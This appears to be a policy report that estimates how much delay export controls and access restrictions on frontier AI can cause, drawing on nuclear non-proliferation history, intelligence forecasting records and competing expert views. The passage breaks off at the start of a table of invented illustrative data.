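# How much delay partial restrictions on advanced AI can buy: the evidence from nuclear proliferation

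## What is restricted and what counts as delay

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States or China, and governments have begun trying to keep rivals from making or using them. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 it went further and, for a little over two weeks, barred foreigners without a licence from using two American models. Some companies also choose to limit which customers may use their strongest systems.

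No restriction now in force closes every way of getting the technology, so asking whether the controls stop China is less useful than asking how much delay they can realistically cause. Most of the debate over them is about time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the purpose of the chip rules as slowing Chinese AI and gaining time for American developers. It predicts that the rules alone will largely fail at this, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI progress depends less on hardware than it did. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a think-tank paper on the same rules, is more hopeful. It cites the Cold War, when limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, coordinated through a committee of Western governments, delayed the bloc's access to technology without preventing it.

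### Lag, lead and delay

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others. It differs from adoption, which is how widely people use a tool they can already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the time for coding assistants to become widespread among programmers at one to four years, while medical AI that matches doctors in research settings often needs three to five more years before hospitals use it widely. A country can therefore have a capability but barely use it. A partial restriction is a barrier that makes a technology more costly or slower to obtain without blocking every way of getting it.

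A follower's lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. The same interval is the leader's lead over that follower. The delay caused by a restriction is the lag with the restriction minus the lag there would have been without it.

A hypothetical case shows why the difference between a rival's lag and the delay caused by controls matters. In January, a leading company builds a model that can do some task. A rival under export controls does the same in October, nine months later. Without the controls, it would still have been five months behind, because it started later and had less money. The controls have therefore delayed it by four months, though their defenders may credit them with all nine. On the next big advance, the rival trails by only six months, and critics say the controls have failed. But if it would have trailed by one month without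 them, the delay has grown from four months to five, even though the lag has shrunk from nine to six.

Delay can also be negative, meaning that a restriction speeds a rival up. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of national dependence on foreign AI, the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe pay for Galileo and China build BeiDou. Similarly, a chip ban that pushes a rival to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected might leave that rival further ahead after ten years than it would have been without the ban. The measured delay can therefore be positive at one date and negative at a later one.

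Observers can measure a lag, at least roughly, from the dates of public releases. Every figure for delay also depends on an estimate of the lag that would have occurred without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

A lead in months is also a poor guide to how long a leader could safely stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, splits a follower's monthly progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. The learning shrinks as the gap closes, since there is less left to copy. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

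T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, with u = δG / a.

Here G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the judgements that the leader is about six months ahead and that the follower would need about twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. These imply that u is about 3.9, meaning that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader.

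The formula also gives a rough sense of how much delay restrictions might cause. Halving δ, as a very effective clampdown on copying might, would lengthen the twelve months to a little over sixteen. Halving a, as a tight limit on chips might, would have almost the same effect. The inputs are forecasters' guesses, so the four extra months are an illustration and should not be used for planning. But separating a follower's own work from what it takes from the leader is useful, because different restrictions affect different parts.

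### The routes by which AI spreads

A follower can acquire a frontier capability in at least eight ways, and each restriction affects only one or two of them. "Compute" in the table means the computing power used to train and run AI models.

| Route | What the follower does | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buys advanced processors, or makes them | Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines |
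| Rented compute | Uses the same processors in someone else's data centre | Licence rules for remote access |
| Remote use | Sends requests to a model on its owner's computers | Access restrictions set by the owner or a government |
| Open weights | Downloads a model's trained parameters and runs them | A decision, or an order, not to publish |
| Distillation | Trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs | Terms of service, account checks and bans |
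| Theft | Copies weights or trade secrets | Security and criminal law |
| Published research | Reads how others did it | Company secrecy |
| Hired staff | Recruits people who know how | Contracts, visas, rules on sharing technology with foreigners |

An export control is a legal rule requiring a licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the main statute for civilian goods with military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) finds that the department has mostly restricted hardware, with only narrow limits on software. Even the hardware rules are partial by design, because chips below a performance threshold are legal to sell. Some chips above it may be sold too. In January 2026, the department moved Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the American frontier,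 from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

Renting is harder to police because the law controls where chips are sent more closely than who uses them. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) cites reports that China's ByteDance was using about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a cloud firm there. In April 2026 the committee described American limits on such access as non-existent. The committee was arguing for new laws and took much of its evidence from press reports, but the American Action Forum also points to a legal gap, describing a bill passed by the House of Representatives that would extend export controls to remote access.

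Access restrictions limit the use of a model rather than the hardware. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable systems. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the limits on 30 June. Such restrictions are quick to impose and reverse because the model never leaves its owner's computers.

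Open weights are at the other extreme. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release such models, describes them as coming with "no undo button". A government can forbid future releases but cannot recall weights that are already public. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the largest models, but only if their developers kept them private. The next administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The US government also cannot decide what Chinese companies publish. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights within days.

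Distillation is hard to stop without turning away customers because it starts from ordinary use. The House Select Committee on China notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns that involved more than 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic itself and measure the scale of the campaigns, not how much the resulting models gained. Theft takes more skill or an insider. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than a thousand files about the company's AI supercomputers while he secretly worked for a start-up in China. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) pointed out that a model is worth stealing as soon as it exists, even before it is released as a product.

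Research and the movement of people are the oldest routes, and governments restrict them least. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and tried to stop its export. The knowledge spread through journals and free software, industry objected, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI staff to weaken controls in a similar way by moving to where the money and computers are. American law already treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the June order could apply to Anthropic's own engineers, though the government exempted them two weeks later.

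These routes can substitute for one another. A company that cannot import a chip may rent it, and one that loses its account may distil a model through a reseller's account. A barrier therefore delays a company only by the extra time the next-best route takes, which may be far less than the barrier's severity suggests. Some routes also depend on each other. Downloaded or stolen weights are of little use without the hardware to run them, and distillation still takes compute, so chip controls can slow even a follower that has solved every other problem.

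The length of the delay also depends on who the follower is. A criminal group that wants help breaking into networks only needs access to one good model, which it can get through open weights or a fraudulent account, so a limit on chip exports to China hardly affects it. A government that wants to train its own frontier models needs tens of thousands of chips every year. The same limit might delay the government by a year without delaying the criminals at all.

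### The nuclear terms

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The knowledge of how to build a bomb got out early, but fissile material is hard to make and requires specialised plants that outsiders can hope to find and inspect. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who helps run a nuclear-weapons grant programme, calls fissile material the limiting factor.

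Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and the other members promised not to acquire them. In return, all members were to have access to civilian nuclear technology, and the armed states agreed to negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the materials and sites that members declare to it, and has wider powers in the 140 or so states that have accepted a stricter protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose exporting countries began meeting after India's 1974 nuclear test, sets voluntary guidelines on sensitive sales. All three have gaps; in the treaty's case, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and members can leave. Iran's parliament was debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from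 NPT* (2026).

Political scientists usually divide a state's progress towards a bomb into three stages: exploration, pursuit and acquisition. During exploration, leaders seriously consider a weapon and let officials or scientists study the option. During pursuit, they have decided to try for one and run a programme to build it. A state reaches acquisition when it has a working weapon, which it generally announces with a test. Most states that explored the option did not end up with a weapon. Sweden, Canada and Australia considered or pursued the bomb without acquiring one, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

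When a policy slows an existing programme, the delay can be measured as extra years between pursuit and acquisition. But a study of programmes alone will miss the effect of a policy that persuades a state never to explore nuclear weapons, because there is no programme to measure.

Nuclear proliferation is the usual comparison for AI because only nine states now have the bomb, far fewer than forecasters expected, even though every barrier to getting it was partial. Political scientists have also used decades of country-by-country records to test statistically which policies limited its spread.

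*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology and collects the standard objections to the comparison. These are that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

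For delay, the weak point in the nuclear analogy is the comparison of fissile material to chips. Robichaud (2023) thought computing power was the most likely equivalent because large clusters of processors are expensive and visible. But bomb fuel has to be produced in a plant, whereas a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. As algorithms improve, a given capability also requires less compute. More actors can therefore reproduce it over time, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the access effect. A chip limit that stops a small country from training a particular model this year may not stop it from training an equally good one three years later.

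## Three answers: years, months, or very little

Several former American officials think that chip controls can keep China years behind if the government enforces them. Some AI policy researchers and security specialists think that restrictions buy only months, mostly against criminals and terrorists, but that those months are worth having. Critics of the nuclear comparison expect restrictions to cause very little delay, or even to speed up a rival. Hardly anyone estimates the delay itself, and most argue instead about the length of the American lead.

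### Years, if the controls hold

The case for years rests on how few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, makes it in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Five firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build most of the advanced machines that a chip factory needs. Because the whole supply chain uses American technology, US law can restrict even chips that no American company designed or made. The first Trump administration used this power in 2020 to cut off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from TSMC, and the Biden administration extended it to all of China. Like bomb fuel, advanced chips come from a handful of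 plants that a few governments can influence.

McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more each year. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, supported them in 2022 but began to have doubts in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model despite the controls. McGuire replies that a company could still train a good model with relatively few chips then, but each new generation needs more compute, so the same shortage does more damage. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might lack the chips to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and he expects Huawei's best chip to go from five times worse than Nvidia's to 17 times worse. He argues that if the American lead grew to 18 to 24 months, China could not offset it by putting AI to work faster. Mallaby pointed out that the lead was three to six months when they spoke.

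In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith (2026) cites the controls on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, as a precedent. The United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying these machines since 2019, and China still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. Feith also treats smuggling and Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as signs that the policy is having an effect. They are good evidence that the controls impose costs on Chinese companies. But a company can pay a high price for chips and lose little time, and Feith does not estimate how many months of delay the shortage has caused.

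Feith and McGuire both concede that the controls leak. Feith cites smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and Dutch and Japanese companies that still sell chipmaking equipment to China. He also describes a gap in the rules that apparently let Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy banned chips for months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told a Harvard forum in October that China makes about four per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. On this account, leaky controls have produced the present lead of about six months, and tighter ones would produce a longer lead. CFR's *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* (2026) discusses a rule that the Commerce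 Department introduced in November to close some of the gaps.

This defence can excuse almost any result, because its supporters can blame a short lead on poor enforcement. McGuire's forecast that the gap will widen is easier to check. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (July 2026), he put China six to eight months behind and accepted that it was not falling further back. He pointed to American chips in Thailand and to distillation. He thinks Washington should respond by cutting off the chips, because distillation replaces only part of the training process.

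For some supporters, the value of a few years' delay depends on what happens by the end of it. Mallaby recalls the head of a major AI company telling him, two or three years earlier, that leaks did not matter because the company had only to slow China down for "three or four years", by which time AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Sullivan and Tal Feldman make the assumptions explicit in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They ask whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) or level off, whether others can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman favour the tightest enforceable controls for a world in which superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is also pursuing it.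 McGuire says that his own case does not depend on a sudden explosion of intelligence, since a longer lead is better at any speed of progress.

Other advocates of restriction worry less about China than about terrorists. Bonnie Jenkins, a former American arms-control official, links the two concerns in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) by placing chip controls in the same tradition as export rules for weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a programme to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that such people could misuse, and building in safeguards against helping attackers. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes their aim as preventing the spread of such models indefinitely, which she thinks is a mistake.

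### Months, and a use for them

Toner, an AI policy researcher, shares most of the fears of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She accepts that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make pathogens, and that somebody will probably try. But she distinguishes the best model from a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so limits on huge clusters of chips can plausibly reduce the number of competitors. The cost of matching any particular capability, however, falls quickly once somebody has reached it, which is known as the access effect. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later.

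She illustrates this by imagining a nuclear technology in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive while catching fewer people.

Toner therefore proposes treating the interval before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can see what is coming and prepare by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities can let preparations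 start earlier. Only the time gained by keeping models private counts as delay.

In a later interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Toner complained that there had been "very little agreement" on the goal of export controls, so officials had no clear way to tell whether the controls were working. In her essay, she had called them useless for stopping someone from putting eight processors in a basement.

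Anthropic tried something like the buffer in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it first to selected organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. An article on Just Security, a national-security law site, defended the scheme as a way to let defenders find and repair flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. It acknowledged that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, and that limiting access to Mythos may slow them down without stopping them. Even that head start was imperfect, since at least one group had already got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise urges businesses to strengthen their defences within a few months.

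The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions but arrive at much the same figure. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They regard chip controls as a modest policy on which reasonable people can differ, and they see value in testing models before release if it gives defenders more time. They worry that restrictions would escalate. A government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and remote access to capable ones, and it might end up licensing releases and limiting where researchers could work. These restrictions could still fail if a much cheaper way of training models were found, and the damage would be worse if the country had prepared no other defence.

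They would therefore put most of the effort into resilience, including better security for hospitals, schools and power grids. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use the time. Aspen Digital (2026) reviewed what followed the Mythos announcement and concluded that the new models had sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. If repairs are the bottleneck, a month's delay gains only the repairs that organisations can make in that month. An article on the national-security site Lawfare supports managed access but acknowledges that delay also holds back useful products and makes a developer's claims about its own model harder for outsiders to check.

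Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that access limits do more harm than good. He says defenders gain more than attackers from strong tools because they outnumber attackers, have more processors, and can check software before they release it. Skilled attackers would rather avoid a commercial model whose owner monitors its use, and they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model that is only a few months behind. His argument is strongest against limits that shut out ordinary defenders. It is weaker against a scheme like Glasswing, which is meant to give some of them the model early, although a small hospital is unlikely to be included.

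Everyone who wants to use the months is also betting that AI will not progress too fast. Toner admits that she would not like the odds if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control of AI systems. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly because firms take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. They do not apply this argument to misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for such a reorganisation.

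### Very little, or a faster rival

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, criticizes the nuclear comparison most directly. It describes three differences between the technologies.

One is that AI has more uses than nuclear technology. The bomb is the most important political application of nuclear technology, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. More people therefore want it, evading controls is more profitable, and denying access does more harm to ordinary users. Klyman and Piliero (2024) also point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no dividing line like the one between reactor fuel and bomb-grade uranium. A power station can run on uranium that is far from bomb grade, so a supplier can sell the fuel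 while forbidding enrichment. But an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The AI Frontiers commentary also argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. It accepts that TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, dominate the chip industry, but argues that this dominance is temporary, given the money China can make by catching up, and incomplete, because smugglers already get around it. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a model needs. The commentary describes nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can obtain without them. AI's lack of such an input is the most important difference for delay, but not all the critics accept it. Klyman and Piliero, who reject the nuclear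 analogy overall, think that governments can control advanced chips.

The remaining difference is that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A country that cannot get the best model can still benefit from a slightly older one, which makes complete exclusion much harder. But gradual benefits, if anything, make partial delay more useful. Slowing a bomb programme stops mattering once the first bomb works, whereas a rival remains at some disadvantage for as long as its models are worse. The paper accepts that superintelligence might bring a sudden, lasting advantage, but treats the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

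They grant that export controls create "a window of time" before competitors catch up, and they want governments to decide what to do with it. This is close to Toner's position, although they would rather put the effort into technical standards and the agencies that already regulate medicines, aircraft and telecommunications.

Chatham House adds that the best model may not decide the contest, because a country can gain more by getting smaller, cheaper models into use quickly than by training the largest one. It also recommends adding other controls, namely thresholds on training compute, limits on who can query a model and how heavily, and checks on cloud companies' customers. A rival would find it harder to evade all of these at once than to evade a chip ban. The Chatham House case is therefore mainly against relying on a single barrier.

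Controls on models have a poor precedent. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. Uren (2026) reached the conclusion in his title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, in June, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints.

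Some opponents of chip controls expect them to make China stronger. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warns that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* takes Huawei, which lost access to American technology in 2019, as proof that controls will not impede Chinese innovation over the longer term. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. This only partly answers the objection, because China may still build its chip industry faster when its companies cannot buy Nvidia's products.

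There is more agreement about restricting the machines that make chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argues that American chip bans are hastening China's rise, but it supports the limits on EUV machines, which it considers far more effective at slowing China than blanket chip bans.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the case for looser controls that depends most openly on timing. It grants that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were only a few years away and required the best American chips, since a short delay could then give the United States a permanent advantage. But it argued in February that progress had "hit a wall", so a ban would only hand the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese manufacturers. Progress did not stall, and within weeks Anthropic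 was restricting Mythos because of its abilities. By the commentary's own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger. It also objects that Chinese companies built highly capable models despite the controls, including one trained entirely on Chinese chips, and that objection still applies.

### The facts in dispute

Nuclear weapons may have stayed rare because most governments never much wanted them. They are expensive and have no commercial use. People who cite nuclear controls as a model for AI assume that the controls worked, but if weak demand explains most of the record, that record offers little reassurance about AI, which companies and governments want for many ordinary purposes.

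The useful figure for AI is how long denial delayed states that never gave up on the bomb. Controls may have discouraged half-hearted governments while barely slowing committed ones, and China is plainly committed to AI. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the American monopoly on the bomb lasted roughly four years, but that figure measures how far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States, not how much denial delayed it.

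McGuire and Feith's argument that chips are a chokepoint holds only if advanced chips remain both scarce in China and necessary for frontier AI. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in November 2026, estimated that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity and a lead of six to nine months. Critics can cite this as evidence that a large compute advantage gains little time. Supporters can reply that China, with its engineers and abundant electricity, might be level or ahead if it had the chips.

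**How quickly others match a new model.** McGuire cares most about how long a Chinese company takes to equal the best American model. Toner and the security specialists care about when people can download and run a model with a particular dangerous ability, which could be much later if the model is too large for their hardware. A hospital that could prepare for an attack in a year may be helpless if it has only eight weeks.

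**Whether states can be persuaded to abstain.** Mallaby thinks the United States chose the wrong priority in 2022 by treating China as the main threat, which made it harder to recruit China into a joint effort to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. He suggests a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the two powers would supply AI to countries that agreed not to release dangerous open-weight models. McGuire answers that China did not join the treaty until 1992 and that it sees arms control as a device Americans used to defeat the Soviet Union. He would pursue a deal on shared dangers while continuing to withhold chips. Sullivan also thinks China is not yet ready to agree on pacing frontier AI, though he expects the two governments to negotiate eventually. Any such bargain has to deal with a problem that Klyman and Piliero raised. The treaty could offer a state a reactor without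 a bomb, but the same AI model may be both useful and dangerous.

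## Why fewer states built nuclear weapons than forecast

Hopes that partial restrictions will work for AI draw on the fact that fewer states built nuclear weapons than officials and experts once expected. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned at a press conference that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Four states had the bomb when he spoke. By the end of the 1970s China and India had also tested one, and Israel and South Africa had secret weapons programmes, so even a generous count comes to eight.

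If fewer states built nuclear weapons than forecast mainly because demand was weak, policy achieved less than it seems. It therefore matters whether the forecasts were reasonable.

### The forecasts and their errors

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of American intelligence estimates and published forecasts. He links Kennedy's figure to a memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had sent a month earlier. McNamara thought that at least eight more states might get the bomb within ten years, and perhaps many more later, because he expected the cost of making one to fall by a factor of two to five. Many of the forecasts name countries, so they are easy to check against what happened. The table shows four of these forecasts.

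| Forecast | States named | Of these, built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960: could make a few weapons within five years | 12 | 3 (France, China, India) |
| McNamara, 1963: might have the bomb within ten years | 8 | 4 (China and Israel within ten years, India and South Africa later) |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966: might have the bomb by 1995 | 24 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
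| CIA, 1975: had the potential and the incentives | 10 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

In 1975 the CIA's analysts were so pessimistic that the most realistic policy they could suggest was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Some optimistic forecasts were also wrong. In 1962 the British analyst Beaton and his co-author John Maddox said that India, Sweden, Israel and Canada could build a bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected this restraint to last. India and Israel later built one. China's nuclear test in 1964 then made Beaton the most pessimistic forecaster in Yusuf's survey.

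Yusuf thinks early forecasters were too pessimistic partly because they assumed that technology, rather than intent, drives proliferation. The National Planning Association, an American research body, based its list on scores of countries' technical and industrial capacity. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. But Beaton and Maddox estimated that Canada had been able to make them since 1957, and it had not done so.

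In 1960, American intelligence analysts began to separate whether a country could build a bomb from whether it wanted one. Their estimate that year named more countries with the means to build a bomb than the 1957 estimate had, adding Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia and Belgium to the second tier. But they judged that no country in that tier was interested, and they expected no new nuclear power in the short term. McNamara's memorandum also graded the motives of its eight candidates. He rated China's desire for a bomb as high and Israel's as moderate to high, and those were the two that had one within ten years. But he put India and South Africa, which both built bombs later, in the low or unclear group. Kennedy left these ratings out when he spoke to the press.

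Forecasters also underestimated how quickly determined states could build a bomb. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1960 analysts correctly expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. In 1962 they pushed the date back, possibly to several years after 1963, because Soviet help had slowed and China seemed to be having technical difficulties. China tested in October 1964. The loss of Soviet help may still have delayed China, since nobody knows when it would have tested otherwise, but the analysts overestimated the delay.

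### How often American intelligence was right

Nicholas Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored American estimates of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. He dropped about a fifth of the judgements as too vague to test, which left 199. He counted a judgement as right if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within their time frame, or gave it worse than even odds and it did not.

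The percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* imply that analysts made 156 correct forecasts and 43 wrong ones. In 26 of the wrong forecasts, they expected a country to pursue nuclear weapons and it did not. In the other 17, they failed to foresee that a country would. The analysts were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for someone who always answered "no".

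All of the analysts' advantage over always answering "no" comes from the 1960s. In 1957 and 1958 they got 21 of 43 judgements right, fewer than they would have by always answering "no", and 18 of their 22 errors were false alarms. From 1960 to 1966 they got 135 of 156 right. The false alarms of the 1950s concerned rich, technically able countries, mostly allies of the United States. Miller lists seven that analysts wrongly suspected at least twice in the 1950s and then judged much more accurately: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany.

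He concludes that the analysts learned from their failures, and he checks several other explanations. The improvement came in 1960, before Kennedy, who gave proliferation more attention than his predecessor, took office. The first American spy satellites photographed China, India and Israel, not the European allies on which the estimates improved most. Only eight of the 13 people who sat on the board supervising the estimates in 1957 were still there a year later, but the same number remained in 1960, when accuracy jumped from 56 to 92 per cent.

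The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more critical of the agencies. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, a profile in the University of Chicago's magazine, he sees the 2003 search for Iraqi weapons as part of a pattern of overestimation going back decades. This is compatible with Miller's finding, because Miller's sample stops in 1966, apart from a check on a 1974 estimate, and includes many countries, such as Poland and Portugal, for which it was easy to forecast "no" correctly.

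### From able to armed

Counting the states that reached each stage on the way to a bomb shows where most of them stopped. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 countries that had the capacity to build nuclear weapons, known as nuclear latency, at some time between 1939 and 2012. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 and define latency as having a working plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The usual source for the later stages is Bleek (2017), *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, a history of each country's choices.

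| Stage | States | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Able to make bomb fuel | 31 or 32 | Fuhrmann and Tkach; Whitlark and Mehta |
| Explored a weapon | 31 | Bleek |
| Launched a weapons programme | 17 | Bleek |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | Bleek |
| Still have them | 9 | Bleek's ten, less South Africa |

The ten exclude Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up. The two figures of 31 match by coincidence. They cover different countries, because a government can study a bomb without owning an enrichment plant, or own a plant and never consider a bomb. The number of programmes is also uncertain. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published Bleek's paper, gives 17 in its summary, but a reprint of that summary gives 16.

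Most countries without nuclear weapons never seriously considered building them. This is true of some 160 of the world's about 195 countries. Many had no means of building a bomb, but several that did still showed no interest. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that now enrich uranium with no intention of making weapons. Inspections and limits on technology sales were not what kept these countries from building a bomb, though their alliances or the Non-Proliferation Treaty may have made them less interested in one.

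The record is much less reassuring for the 31 states that explored nuclear weapons. Of these, 17 went on to launch a programme, and ten of those succeeded. Evidence of prevention should be easiest to find among the seven that launched a programme but did not finish, including Iraq and Libya, and the 14 that only studied the idea.

The funnel cannot show what share of these 21 were stopped by outsiders, however, because policy also affects how much a government wants a bomb. The American analysts of 1960 thought their European allies would forgo nuclear weapons as long as they trusted American protection. If the analysts were right, some of what looks like low demand was the result of successful prevention. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the fear that power reactors would lead to bombs helped prevent that outcome, because it prompted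 outside pressure on the countries that built reactors, and that those countries also had more to lose from sanctions.

Bias can also lead people to give policy too much credit. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have misread nuclear history since the 1960s. Someone who assumes that every state that can build the bomb wants it will credit policy whenever one doesn't build it.

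### How the statistical studies work

Political scientists have tried to separate these influences with statistics. They divide the data into country-years, so that Sweden in 1955 is one row and Sweden in 1956 is another. Each row records the country's circumstances that year, such as its income, enemies and alliances, and whether it started a weapons programme. A hazard model estimates the chance that a country starts a programme in a given year, if it has not already started one.

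The numbers below are invented. They cover 2,000 country-years and concern the effect of having a protector, a stronger state that has promised to defend the country.

| Country | Country-years | Programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
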